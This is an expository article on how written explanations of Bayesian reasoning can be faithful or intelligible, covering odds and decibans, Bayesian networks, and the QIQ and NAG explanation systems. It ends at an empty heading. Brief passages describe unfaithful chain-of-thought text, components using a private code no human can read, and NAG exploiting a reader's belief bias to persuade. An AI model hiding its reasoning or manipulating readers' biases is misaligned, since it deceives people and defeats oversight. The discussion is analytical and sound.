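# Faithful and intelligible written explanations of probabilistic reasoning

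## How evidence changes a probability, and what an explanation of it can be true to

Probabilistic reasoning reaches conclusions that hold with some probability rather than for certain. A doctor reasons this way from a test result to a disease, and a court does so when it weighs testimony. Since the 1980s, engineers have also built computer programs that do it by explicit calculation. Such a program might report that a patient has a 53% chance of carrying an infection, and a written explanation tells the reader how the evidence leads to that figure. Explanations are hard to write because the arithmetic is often counterintuitive, and because a "good" explanation may mean one that matches the calculation, one that people can follow, or one that people believe. Language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, now write out reasoning too, but the computation behind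 their text is much harder to inspect than an explicit calculation.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation starts from the probability of a claim before the evidence comes in, called the prior, and ends with its probability afterwards, the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so that 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99:

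posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that 1% of the people who visit a clinic carry an infection, and that a test comes out positive for 80% of carriers and 4% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 80 divided by 4, or 20. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of infection by 20, from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. Counting people gives the same figure. Of 10,000 visitors, 80 of the 100 carriers and 396 of the 9,900 others test positive, so 80 of the 476 people who test positive are carriers.

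Evidence can favour a claim by twenty to one and still leave it probably false. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online mathematics reference, gives a more extreme example. It takes a prior of 1 in 100,000 for HIV among blood donors (from a Chinese study that the page does not cite) and a screening test with a likelihood ratio of about 500. After a positive result, the chance that the donor has HIV is still only roughly 1 in 200. Philosophers sum this up in the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* applies the same point to medicine, where a diagnosis has to take account of the base rate, or how common each disorder is among people like the patient.

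Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds of a claim is the logarithm of its odds, and the statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, summarizes the rule as initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. Alan Turing, who used the idea in wartime codebreaking, named the unit of weight of evidence the ban and worked in tenths of a ban, or decibans. A likelihood ratio of 20 is about 13 decibans. Good estimates that one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, is close to the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

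Here is the clinic example again, with three independent pieces of evidence that each have a likelihood ratio of 20:

| Evidence so far | Odds | Log-odds (decibans) | Probability | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 99 | −20.0 | 1.0% | |
| One piece | 20 : 99 | −6.9 | 16.8% | 15.8 |
| Two pieces | 400 : 99 | +6.1 | 80.2% | 63.4 |
| Three pieces | 8,000 : 99 | +19.1 | 98.8% | 18.6 |

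Each piece of evidence adds the same 13 decibans, but in percentage points the second looks four times as strong as the first, only because the starting probability was different. This makes the update hard to put into words. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) describes a template from 1990 that chose a phrase by dividing the new probability by the old one. It used "a great deal more likely" for a ratio of five or more and "much more likely" for a ratio between two and a half and five. This template would give the second piece a weaker phrase than the first, though the two are equally strong. The review also reports an experiment in which the phrases people chose depended mostly on the difference between the two probabilities (the last column of the table), which does not measure the strength of evidence either.

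Decibans from separate pieces of evidence can be added only if the pieces are independent of each other, both among cases where the claim is true and among cases where it is false. Two nurses who read the same test strip do not supply 26 decibans between them. When pieces overlap, the second adds only the decibans that correspond to its likelihood ratio given the first.

### Bayesian networks and message passing

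Overlap is normal, and a Bayesian network is a way to keep track of it. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Each variable also has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. The clinic example becomes a small network if exposure to a sick relative can lead to infection, and infection can lead to both a positive test and a fever.

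| Variable | Arrow from | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | none | 20% |
| Infection | exposure | 3% if exposed, 0.5% if not |
| Positive test | infection | 80% if infected, 4% if not |
| Fever | infection | 60% if infected, 10% if not |

Together these seven numbers determine the probability of every combination. The probability that a patient is exposed, infected, positive and feverish is 0.20 × 0.03 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 0.3%. The 1% prior for infection also follows from the table, since 0.20 × 3% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 1%.

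When a positive test result comes in, one way to update the other probabilities is message passing, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in the 1980s. The program sends short lists of numbers along the arrows in both directions and combines the lists that arrive at each variable.

1. From the test, the program sends infection the pair 0.80 and 0.04, the probability of a positive result with and without the infection.
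2. From exposure comes the forecast for infection, 0.01 and 0.99. The program multiplies the pairs term by term, gets 0.008 and 0.0396, and rescales them to add up to one. Infection now stands at 16.8%.
3. The program sends the new figure on to fever, whose probability rises from 10.5% to 18.4%.
4. It also sends a message back up to exposure. Exposed people test positive 6.28% of the time and unexposed people 4.38%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.43, so exposure rises from 20% to 26%.

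The same test result provides 13 decibans of evidence about infection but fewer than 2 about exposure. Evidence usually weakens like this as it passes from one variable to the next, because each link is uncertain. The procedure gives exact answers in networks without loops. Lacave and Díez point out that models of real problems almost always have loops, which require methods that need more computation.

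Readers find it odd that information also flows against the arrows, which run from cause to effect, and that a new observation can create or cut a dependence between two variables. Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020) note both properties in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*. If a doctor establishes for certain that the patient is infected, the test result no longer changes the probability of exposure. When two causes share an effect, observing that effect can create a dependence between them, so that evidence for one cause lowers belief in the other. This is called explaining away.

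Lacave and Díez attribute the difficulty to Bayesian networks being a normative method, one that computes what probability theory prescribes whether or not anybody thinks that way. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, instead used if-then rules that imitated human experts, and it could explain a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied. Lacave and Díez judge normative systems more accurate and more robust than rule-based ones, but for the same reason more foreign to their users. This is a practical handicap, because an experiment in the MYCIN project found physicians very reluctant to accept advice when they could not see where it came from. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, locate the difficulty more exactly. They consider the network's diagram and tables a clear representation, but say that users without training in probability cannot follow the inference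 performed on them.

### The answer, the model and the steps

Suppose the program reports 17% for the infection and a patient asks why. One possible reply is that 17% of people her age carry the infection and she is a typical case. This reply is true to the program's answer, but not to the reasoning that produced it. Fidelity is the technical word for how closely the answer implied by an explanation matches the system's own. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes two ways to measure it. If the explanation is a small model, such as a decision tree, researchers count how often it reproduces the system's decisions. If it is a text, they show people the input and the explanation, without the system, and ask them to work out what the system decided.

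Another reply is that positive results are twenty times as common among carriers as among non-carriers, but carriers are so rare that most positive results still come from non-carriers. Each part of this explanation matches something in the network's tables, so it is true to the relations in the probabilistic model. It does not specify the order in which the program did its calculations.

A reply that covered the arithmetic could be: "The program multiplied 0.01 by 0.80 and 0.99 by 0.04, then rescaled the results." This is true to the steps if the program used message passing. A different program could list all sixteen combinations of the four variables, add up the probabilities of the eight that include a positive test, and calculate the share of that total from combinations that include an infection. It would also get 16.8%. The step-by-step reply would be false for that program, but the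 reply about rare carriers would be as good as before.

Early explanation systems differed in whether they described the algorithm's computation. A method by Sember and Zukerman (1990), which Lacave and Díez review, built its sentences from the quantities that message passing computes. For instance, it told the user that belief in a variable had gone up because the support from its causes had gone up. It worked only in networks without loops. INSITE, which Suermondt developed in 1992, left findings out and recalculated to measure how far the conclusion moved. This works with any algorithm, so it reveals nothing about the one that ran. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the size of the network.

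The distinction also exposes a weakness in how researchers test explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, an assumption they report but don't endorse. For Bayesian networks, it is plainly wrong if "process" means steps, since any two exact algorithms agree on every case, even when their steps differ. Comparing answers can therefore show that an explanation is wrong, but not that it describes the steps correctly.

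For language models, the middle target is mostly absent, because a language model has no table of probabilities to compare the text with, only a very large set of learned numerical weights. The step-by-step text that it writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, may or may not reflect how the model used those weights. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can currently observe the decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

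An explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong about the world. Naik and Turán distinguish explaining a model from explaining the phenomenon it models. Even a perfect explanation of the clinic's network would mislead the patient if the true infection rate were 5% rather than the rate the network uses.

### Faithful, intelligible, plausible, persuasive

A faithful explanation accurately reflects the computation that produced the answer. An intelligible explanation is one that its intended reader can follow and use correctly. An easy way to check intelligibility is to ask the patient what her figure would have been at a clinic where 10% of visitors carry the infection. Her odds would be 1:9 times 20, or 20:9, which is a probability of about 69%. If she understood the first explanation, she should at least say "much higher". An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a reader,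 and persuasive if it raises the reader's belief in the conclusion, whether or not that belief is warranted.

The last two, plausibility and persuasiveness, are easy to confuse. An explanation's looking right to a reader is different from its changing her belief. If a patient assumed that a positive test meant she was almost certainly infected, a sound explanation of the 17% should do both, lowering her belief that she is infected. Yet Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives persuasiveness as another name for it. "Faithfulness" also has a second, separate meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that work on made-up content often uses the word for agreement between a model's output and the user's input.

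Jacovi and Goldberg mainly argue that plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests. A system that learns to write explanations by copying human-written ones will produce plausible text, but the text may have nothing to do with the decision. They imagine a judge who reads such an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who takes it for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. Showing that people do better work with the explanations doesn't establish that they are faithful either. In their counterexample, a made-up system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and their results would improve, even though every highlight was meaningless.

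They conclude that people's opinions of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. That seems right for language models. It matters less for a Bayesian network, because anyone with the probability tables and a record of the run can check a sentence against them, regardless of how well it reads.

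An explanation can also be faithful but unintelligible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one component turns a model's internal state into text and another rebuilds the state from that text. The two components could end up using a private code in which ordinary words stand for arbitrary internal directions. The second component could then rebuild the state perfectly from text that no human could understand.

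### What a readable account leaves out

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that an interpretation is by definition an approximation and so loses information. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an interpretation can be faithful enough for a given use. Their definition is a little too strong for Bayesian networks, because a complete trace of the calculation would be perfectly faithful, though too long to read. Listing every combination of values takes sixteen entries for four two-valued variables and more than a billion for thirty. Message passing takes far fewer steps, but a loop-free network of 100 variables still has 99 links and needs a message each way along every one, which makes 198 messages with arithmetic at each variable. Any readable account therefore has to leave out some of the calculation.

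Hennessy and colleagues choose what to say in a separate stage, before deciding how to say it, and they observe that long chains of variables make it unclear what to include. The choice also depends on the reader, since a developer looking for a bad table entry wants to see the inner workings, which don't interest a doctor.

Programs use rules of thumb to select what to include in an explanation. BANTER, a medical training tool of the 1990s, described the shortest and strongest paths from the evidence to the diagnosis, and scored each path by the smallest change in probability at any variable along it. In the clinic network, the path from the test through infection to exposure would score about 6 percentage points, because the smallest change is the one at exposure. Other systems print only items above an importance threshold, which the user can lower to see more.

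Leaving out items below a threshold can make an explanation badly misleading, because small items add up. In Arbital's example, five independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 2 each raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 97%. If five such findings are added to the positive test at the clinic, each is worth 3 decibans and the test is worth 13. A program that prints only items above 10 decibans will mention the test and omit the findings, although together they are worth 15. A reader who starts from the 1% prior and follows the printed explanation correctly gets 17%, while the full calculation gives odds of 640 to 99, or 87%.

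## QIQ, 1990: two written explanations of the same inference

QIQ, short for "Qualitative Interface to the Quantitative", was a prototype program that put the results of Bayesian networks into English. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Max Henrion and Marek Druzdzel (1990) used it to illustrate two ways of explaining an inference. One follows the evidence through the network and gives the direction of each change. The other compares a few stories that would account for the evidence. Leaving out items below an importance threshold can hide their combined effect. The story method also leaves out unlikely stories, but QIQ prints their combined probability so that readers can see how much they add up to.

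Henrion and Druzdzel kept the exact calculation and tried to make only the explanation resemble human reasoning. They did not want to return to programs that imitate human experts, such as MYCIN, because these also copy the experts' mistakes. To write explanations that resembled human reasoning, they first needed to find out how people reason about such problems.

### Harry's sneeze

They recorded people thinking aloud as they worked on short puzzles. In one, Harry is visiting a new acquaintance when he starts to sneeze. He may be getting a cold, or a cat in the house may have set off an allergy. Before the sneeze, he would have thought these equally unlikely. He sees small paw prints on the furniture, and then hears a small dog bark in the next room. The task is to judge how likely a cold is at each stage.

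Most people answered easily. They thought a cold was about as likely as not after the sneeze and less likely after the paw prints, because a cat would explain the sneezing. They thought a cold was more likely again after the barking, because a dog would explain the prints. They used almost no numbers and relied heavily on cause and effect.

Henrion and Druzdzel found two strategies in the recordings. Some people traced the effect of each clue from one event to the next. More often, people put together one or two complete stories, such as one in which Harry has a cold, there is no cat, and the dog left the prints, and then judged which was more likely. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or how many used each strategy, so it's good evidence that both strategies exist but weak evidence about how common they are.

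The network behind the puzzle has seven yes-or-no variables. Each arrow has a causal strength, the probability that the cause, if present, is enough to produce the effect.

| Variable | Probability or causes |
|---|---|
| Cold | 8% |
| Cat in the house | 10% |
| Dog in the house | 10% |
| Allergy attack | cat (strength 80%) |
| Sneezing | cold (90%), allergy (90%) |
| Paw prints | cat (50%), dog (50%), anything else (10%) |
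| Barking | dog (50%) |

When several causes are present, each has its own independent chance of producing the effect. This arrangement is a "noisy OR". If Harry has both a cold and an allergy, he fails to sneeze only if both causes fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, so he sneezes 99% of the time. Working through the whole network gives these figures:

| | At the start | After the sneeze | After the paw prints | After the barking |
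|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 8.0% | 52.3% | 26.7% | 44.8% |
| Allergy | 8.0% | 52.3% | 80.3% | 60.5% |
| Cat | 10.0% | 53.3% | 81.9% | 61.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 10.0% | 18.0% | 100% |

The people in the study therefore got all three answers about the cold roughly right. The paper prints 0.44 for the final probability of a cold, apparently because QIQ added shares it had already rounded.

### Following the effect of the barking

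Henrion and Druzdzel call the first kind of explanation qualitative belief propagation. Their explanation of what the barking does to the probability of a cold has four steps:

1. Barking is a sign that there is a dog.
2. A dog would account for the paw prints, so they are now weaker evidence of a cat.
3. A cat is less likely, so an allergy is less likely.
4. An allergy is now a poorer explanation of the sneezing, so a cold is more likely.

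To produce this, a program needs only a plus or minus sign for each step, and it multiplies the signs together. A step along an arrow takes the arrow's sign, whether it goes from cause to effect or from effect to cause. All the arrows in Harry's network are positive, because each cause makes its effect more likely. Steps 2 and 4 are negative, because they go from one cause to a rival cause of something Harry has already observed. Two positive and two negative signs multiply to a positive one, so barking raises the probability of a cold.

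The explanation is easy to follow and every step is correct, but it leaves out how much each probability changes. The barking changes the probability of the dog from 18% to 100%, the cat from 82% to 62%, the allergy from 80% to 60% and the cold from 27% to 45%. The wording would be the same if the probability of the cold had risen only to 28%. Henrion and Druzdzel took their definition of a positive sign from Michael Wellman's work on qualitative networks, and it requires only that the probability does not fall.

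The dog only partly cancels out the paw prints, so the probability of a cold stays below 52%, although a reader might also expect it to return to that figure. The prints remain some evidence of a cat even when there is a dog. With a dog in the house, the paw prints have a probability of 77.5% if there is also a cat and 55% if there isn't. Measured as weight of evidence, the paw prints count for 4.8 decibans against a cold and the barking for only 3.5 decibans in favour of one.

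The 1990 method works only in networks without loops, where evidence can reach each variable by a single path. Suppose that Harry is also allergic to dogs. Barking now makes an allergy less likely by the old path, through the paw prints and the cat, and more likely by a new one, directly from the dog. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers. If a dog has a 10% chance of triggering his allergy, the barking still raises the probability of a cold, from 25% to 31%. If the chance is 80%, the barking lowers it from 16% to 10%. All the signs are the same in both cases, so signs alone cannot determine the direction of the change. *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 1993) extended sign propagation to networks with loops and gave an efficient algorithm for it, but resolving conflicts of this kind still requires numbers.

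### When explaining away holds

Steps 2 and 4 of the explanation are examples of explaining away. Other researchers had already discussed the idea informally, and Henrion and Druzdzel stated exactly when it applies. Take two possible causes that are independent of each other until somebody observes their common effect. Once the effect is known to have happened, learning that one cause is present lowers the probability of the other if and only if:

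P(effect | both causes) × P(effect | neither) < P(effect | first only) × P(effect | second only)

If the two sides are equal, learning about one cause doesn't change the probability of the other. If the left side is larger, learning that one cause is present makes the other more likely. When the effect has other causes, the two sides must be compared with those held fixed.

The condition follows from Bayes' rule and means that the effect is weaker evidence for one cause when the other is present. Without a dog, the paw prints' likelihood ratio in favour of a cat is 0.55 to 0.10, or 5.5. With a dog, it is 0.775 to 0.55, or only 1.4. The left side of the inequality is 0.775 × 0.10, or about 0.08, and the right side is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. For sneezing, the left side is zero, because Harry never sneezes without a cold or an allergy. Henrion and Druzdzel show that causes joined by a noisy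 OR always satisfy the condition.

Other pairs of causes don't compete. The paper's example is smoke, which can come from a fire, which needs both flammable material and a source of ignition, or from something else. Suppose smoke appears 90% of the time when both are present and 10% of the time otherwise. The left side is then 0.09 and the right side 0.01, so someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material should think a source of ignition *more* likely. A program that treated the possible causes of an observed effect as always competing would get this wrong.

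Wellman had used a similar test that adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them. The two tests can give different results. Suppose an effect has a probability of 0.9 with both causes, 0.4 with either one alone and 0.1 with neither. The sums are 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which suggests that the causes reinforce each other. The products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the causes explain each other away.

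### Comparing stories

A scenario explanation starts from complete stories, each of which gives a value to every relevant variable. A story's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. In one story that includes Harry's sneeze, he has a cold and there is no cat. Its probability is 0.08 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.065. In another, he has no cold and a cat triggers his allergy. Its probability is 0.92 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.066. The probabilities of all the stories that include a sneeze add up to 0.139, so these two account for 47% and 48% of the total.

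The paper prints QIQ's explanation of the probability of a cold at two points:

| Story | After the sneeze | After all three clues |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, no cat and so no allergy | 47% | 38% |
| Cold, and a cat causing an allergy | not listed | 5% |
| Other stories with a cold | 6% | 1% |
| No cold, and a cat causing an allergy | 48% | 56% |
| QIQ's conclusion about a cold | 52%, "slightly more likely than not" | 44%, "fairly unlikely" |

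By the final stage, every story includes the dog, because only a dog could have barked. The first column adds up to 101% because of rounding, and the 56% share should be 55%.

After listing the stories, QIQ compares the most probable ones and explains why their probabilities differ. For the sneeze alone, it notes that having a cold is much less likely than not having one (8% against 92%), although the absence of a cat is much more likely than its presence (90% against 10%). This is a good explanation of a result that could seem strange. The sneezing requires one of two rare causes, and they are about equally rare, so each gets about half of the probability.

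The shares in the second result are correct apart from rounding, but the reasons given for them are worse than those for the first. QIQ now describes the story with a cold and no cat as "somewhat less likely" than the story with a cat and no cold. It gives the same two reasons as before, with the same numbers, so they can't account for the change. The ratio between the two stories fell from 0.98 to 0.69 because a cat and a dog together are more likely to leave paw prints than a dog alone (77.5% against 55%). QIQ omits this comparison, even though its stated rule was to mention any probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 1.2.

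The scenario explanation also doesn't show how the probability of a cold changed with each piece of evidence. Someone who reads only the two printed results sees it go from 52% to 44% and could conclude that a barking dog is evidence against a cold, when the barking actually raised the probability from 27%. The paper doesn't print a scenario explanation for the stage in between, when the story with a cold and no cat had a share of 18% and the story with a cat and no cold had 73%. A user who had all three explanations in a row could see the shares fall and recover, but would still have to work out why a barking dog should matter to a cold, which the four steps of qualitative propagation explain.

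Scenarios do have an advantage in networks with loops. If Harry were allergic to dogs as well as cats, the program would multiply one more set of probabilities into each story, and the conflict between the two paths would not appear in the totals.

### How much to leave out

A full list of stories gives the exact answer but soon becomes too long to read, so QIQ shortens it. It drops variables that make no difference to the question, which is why the dog doesn't appear in the explanation of the sneeze alone. It then groups the least probable stories into a single line and mentions only the larger differences when it compares the rest. Users can change the cut-off for stories to make the explanation longer and more precise or shorter and rougher.

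The paper gives two versions of this cut-off. In one, QIQ groups the stories that together contribute less than 15% of the probability on their side of the question. In the other, it lists a story only if that story alone contributes more than 10%. The two rules give different results for the explanation after the barking. The story with both a cold and an allergy makes up about 12% of the total probability of a cold, so the 10% rule would list it. Together with the remaining stories, it makes up 14.5%, so the 15% rule would group it. QIQ listed it, which fits the 10% rule, though the program may have been running with a different setting.

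Henrion and Druzdzel argue that omitting stories usually does little harm because two to four of them tend to hold most of the probability. Whether they do depends on how many uncertain variables matter to the question. If there were twenty, each with an independent 10% chance of being abnormal, the most probable story would be that nothing is abnormal, and its probability would be only 12%. The next twenty stories would have about 1.4% each. A short list would then leave most of the probability in the line for "other" stories, so readers could see that the list was incomplete but would get little explanation.

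Henrion and Druzdzel also suggest that a medical program should consider the stakes when deciding what to leave out, because an unlikely story that ends in death may deserve a mention more than a likelier one with trivial consequences. They note that psychologists had mostly studied reasoning by stories as a source of bias. To counter this bias, QIQ chose the stories by calculation and printed their shares, so that a vivid story would not get more weight than its probability justified.

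### What "unlikely" means

QIQ prints a phrase for each probability, usually with the number. It describes the probability of an event with a phrase such as "unlikely", and the strength of a cause with a frequency word such as "commonly". Users can choose one of three scales that match phrases to numbers, or supply their own. Two of the scales come from earlier experiments, and Henrion and Druzdzel compiled the third from the literature.

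*Verbal uncertainty expressions* (Druzdzel, 1989) found that researchers defended verbal expressions of probability as easier to deal with than numbers and less likely to give a false impression of precision. The second argument has some force here, because nobody has measured the probability that Harry's new acquaintance owns a cat. But QIQ converts each number to a phrase with a fixed scale, whether the number came from a large study or a guess, so its phrases don't become vaguer when the numbers are less certain.

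The experiments that Henrion and Druzdzel reviewed show that people mostly agree on how to rank probability phrases but differ considerably on the numbers they assign to them. The numbers also vary with the subject. Nuclear safety engineers mean something quite different by "uncommon" than doctors do, and "unlikely" may suggest one number for an allergy to an antibiotic and another for death during an operation. People also give a phrase a wider range when someone else uses it than when they use it themselves. QIQ therefore allowed a different scale for each event, though its designers expected a few scales to be enough for any one network.

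Even a reader who knew the scale could be misled by the words alone. QIQ calls a cat "unlikely" at 10% but a cold "very unlikely" at 8%, which makes a gap of two percentage points look important. It also calls paw prints from another source "very unlikely" at 10%, the same probability as the cat. More seriously, its conclusions about Harry's cold go from "slightly more likely than not" to "fairly unlikely" when the probability falls by less than eight points, to 44%. QIQ's scale included "less likely than not", which would have described 44% better.

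QIQ chooses phrases for comparing two probabilities based on the difference between them, following an experiment that Henrion had helped to run and that Lacave and Díez report. It calls 38% "much more likely" than 5% but 90% "a great deal more likely" than 10%, although the ratios, about eight and nine, are similar. This is a weakness for rare events. If one cause has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, the probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a scale based on differences would treat them as almost equal. But the first cause is a hundred times as likely, and that ratio is what matters if one of the two must have caused what was observed.

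Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, based a scale on evidence of how people use probability phrases, and it was more effective than the scale in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), a study of phrases in intelligence reports, notes that readers often ignore the official guidelines that give the phrases' numerical meanings. QIQ avoids this problem by putting the number next to the phrase, so readers don't have to look it up. Later systems for explaining Bayesian networks also describe the strength of each step in words, which QIQ's propagation did not do.

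### Evidence from users

Henrion and Druzdzel say that an initial experiment by Druzdzel suggested the explanations gave users more insight. They report no figures and say that firmer conclusions would need larger comparisons under a range of conditions. Druzdzel's *List of Publications* includes a January 1990 technical report on scenario-based explanations, listed under work of limited circulation. Judging by the report's title, the experiment may have covered only the scenario method. In that case, the four-step explanation, which best shows why the dog matters, would not have been tested on users.

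*Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (Šutovský, 2013) describes the experiment as a study of what people learned and of their insight into the system's reasoning. Those outcomes are closer to intelligibility than to persuasion, but they don't show that QIQ helped anyone make better judgements. Šutovský knew of only one experiment that had measured how explaining a Bayesian network affected people's decisions, a 1993 study by Suermondt (who developed INSITE) and Gregory Cooper. It found that a suitable explanation could improve those decisions.

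QIQ's ideas had some influence on later software. Elvira, a program several Spanish universities developed for building Bayesian networks, followed Druzdzel's proposals for describing a network in words. But Lacave and Díez reviewed the field in 2002 and found that real applications seldom used any of the explanation methods, and that most expert systems of the time gave even poorer explanations than MYCIN had.

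## NAG: arguments checked for correctness and for their effect on the reader

QIQ let users change its cut-offs and phrase scales, but it did not account for what a particular reader already believed. *Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis* (Zukerman, McConachy and Korb, 1998) describes a program that did, the Nice Argument Generator (NAG). NAG keeps two Bayesian networks for each subject. The normative model represents the developers' best understanding of the subject, and the user model represents what they presume the reader believes about it. An argument is "nice" if it is strong enough in both models.

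### From a claim to an argument

NAG starts with a claim to argue for, called the goal, and two target ranges for its probability, one for each network. The targets need not be high. To raise doubts about something, an operator could ask for 50% to 60%. NAG then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks out propositions related to the goal and to whatever the reader has just read.
2. It searches other sources, such as databases and sets of if-then rules, for more evidence and more links.
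3. It builds an "argument graph" from the parts that the two networks have in common, and calculates the goal's probability twice, once with each network's numbers.
4. If both results are in range, it trims the argument and presents it. If not, it starts again from the larger graph.

For step 1, NAG uses a web of associated concepts on top of each network. Activation spreads through the web from the topics under discussion and fades over time, which roughly imitates human attention. Without spreading activation, NAG produced the same argument in all but one of the test runs but took about two to four times as long.

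In the paper's main example, the goal is to argue that a large asteroid rich in the metal iridium struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. The reader has just read a short introduction about the extinction of the dinosaurs and the spread of giant sequoias in California around that time. NAG collects these events, along with the discovery of iridium deposits from the period and an explosion that threw up material. Its search adds a giant crater, a tidal wave and material blocking out the sun. The first test fails in both networks because, of the evidence the reader already accepts, only the iridium deposits are connected to the asteroid. In the next cycle, NAG finds that blocking out the sun would have cooled the Earth, which connects the asteroid to the dinosaurs and the sequoias. It also finds that a giant crater was discovered in the Gulf of Mexico, and both probabilities are now in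 range.

NAG then searches for the smallest argument that still passes. It drops the tidal wave, which contributes little, and the branch about the crater, because the argument reaches its targets without it. But a reader who asked why the program favoured an asteroid would surely want to hear about the crater. NAG's argument is sufficient for the goal but may leave out much of the evidence in its normative model.

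### The reader's limits and biases

The user model in Korb, McConachy and Zukerman's *A Cognitive Model of Argumentation* represents a reader who, unlike a perfect reasoner, has limited attention and may make any of three common errors.

One error that NAG models is belief bias, the tendency to give evidence more weight when it supports an existing belief. NAG multiplies the likelihood ratio of favourable evidence by a factor that depends on the reader's prior. The factor is 1 when the prior is 50%, higher if the reader already believes the claim and lower if she doesn't. Another error is overconfidence, which makes likely events seem more likely and unlikely ones less likely. When NAG has only the frequency of an event, it moves the reader's presumed probability towards 0% or 100%.

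The third error is the base rate fallacy, or ignoring the prior. In a well-known puzzle, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The prior odds of 15:85 and the likelihood ratio of 4 give posterior odds of 60:85, or a 41% probability that the taxi was blue. Most people answer 80%, as if the two colours were equally common. Suppose NAG had to argue that the taxi was blue, with a target probability of 75% to 85% in both the user model and the normative model. For a reader who ignored the prior completely, the witness's report would be enough in the user model but not in the normative model, so NAG would have to find more evidence.

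Korb and his co-authors call these methods simple and "probably naive". People's errors depend on the situation. For example, if the puzzle states that green taxis cause 85% of the accidents, people do take the figure into account, and a fixed curve cannot predict that. The model also leaves out any effect an argument's length might have on the reader's confidence.

A setting called "system attitude" controls how far NAG may exploit the reader's errors. In one example, NAG has to convince Professor H that Dr. A, a job applicant he already thinks well of, is very likely to publish often. She has good qualifications and publications but did badly in her interview. A short argument from these facts gives a probability of 70% in the normative model, but the user model, which includes his belief bias, predicts that he will end up at 90%. NAG presents the short argument if the setting allows it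 to exploit this bias, and otherwise has to build a longer one with more evidence.

The same method can also protect readers from their own errors. Suppose Professor J is about to reject Dr. C because his CV lists weak universities. NAG's argument would normally rely on Dr. C's publications and references, but if NAG models the professor as overconfident, it also includes Dr. C's ability and his book contract.

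### Choosing what not to say

*Deciding What Not to Say*, by McConachy, Korb and Zukerman, describes how NAG shortens a successful argument. NAG tries removing whole lines of reasoning, then individual premises. After each deletion it recalculates the goal's probability in both networks, and it puts the item back if the result is out of range. This is better than a fixed importance threshold, under which many small omissions can add up to a large one.

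NAG also leaves out intermediate conclusions that the reader can infer. To test one, it copies the conclusion and the statements that directly support it from the user model, sets the conclusion's probability to 50%, and calculates how far the statements raise it. NAG omits the conclusion if the statements raise its probability far enough and the simulation of attention shows that the reader will still have them in mind.

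The paper's example is about two fictional countries, and the goal is that Phobos is building nuclear weapons. The full graph includes reports of Phobos buying more polonium and uranium, reconnaissance of its reactors, and its rivalry with Deimos, which has nuclear weapons. The shortened argument has two parts:

- Phobos and Deimos are rivals and Deimos has nuclear weapons, so Phobos may be building them too.
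- Trade monitors have documented increased purchases of polonium and uranium by Phobos, which strongly suggests that it is building them.

NAG dropped the line of reasoning about the reactors because it was unnecessary. It also dropped a magazine's report of the rivalry, because the reader already believed that the countries were rivals. The reader has to infer that Phobos has a nuclear-armed rival and that it actually bought more polonium, but both inferences are easy.

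The argument has a worse gap, which NAG's test could not detect. It omits the reason polonium matters, which is that polonium has few uses and one of them is in the devices that start a nuclear explosion. McConachy and his co-authors explain this to their own readers, but in the network the fact affects only the strength of the link between polonium and weapons. It isn't a separate proposition, so NAG can't include it in the argument. The user model represents the reader as accepting the link, but a reader who has never heard of polonium will not see why it matters.

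The developers wrote the English for this example by hand from NAG's graph. By 1999, NAG could produce its own sentences. In *Exploratory Interaction with a Bayesian Argumentation System*, Zukerman, McConachy and colleagues describe a version that recognizes patterns such as explaining away and has a grammar for putting each one into words. Readers could also ask NAG to leave out a proposition, or ask what would follow if a proposition were more or less likely.

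### Correct and convincing

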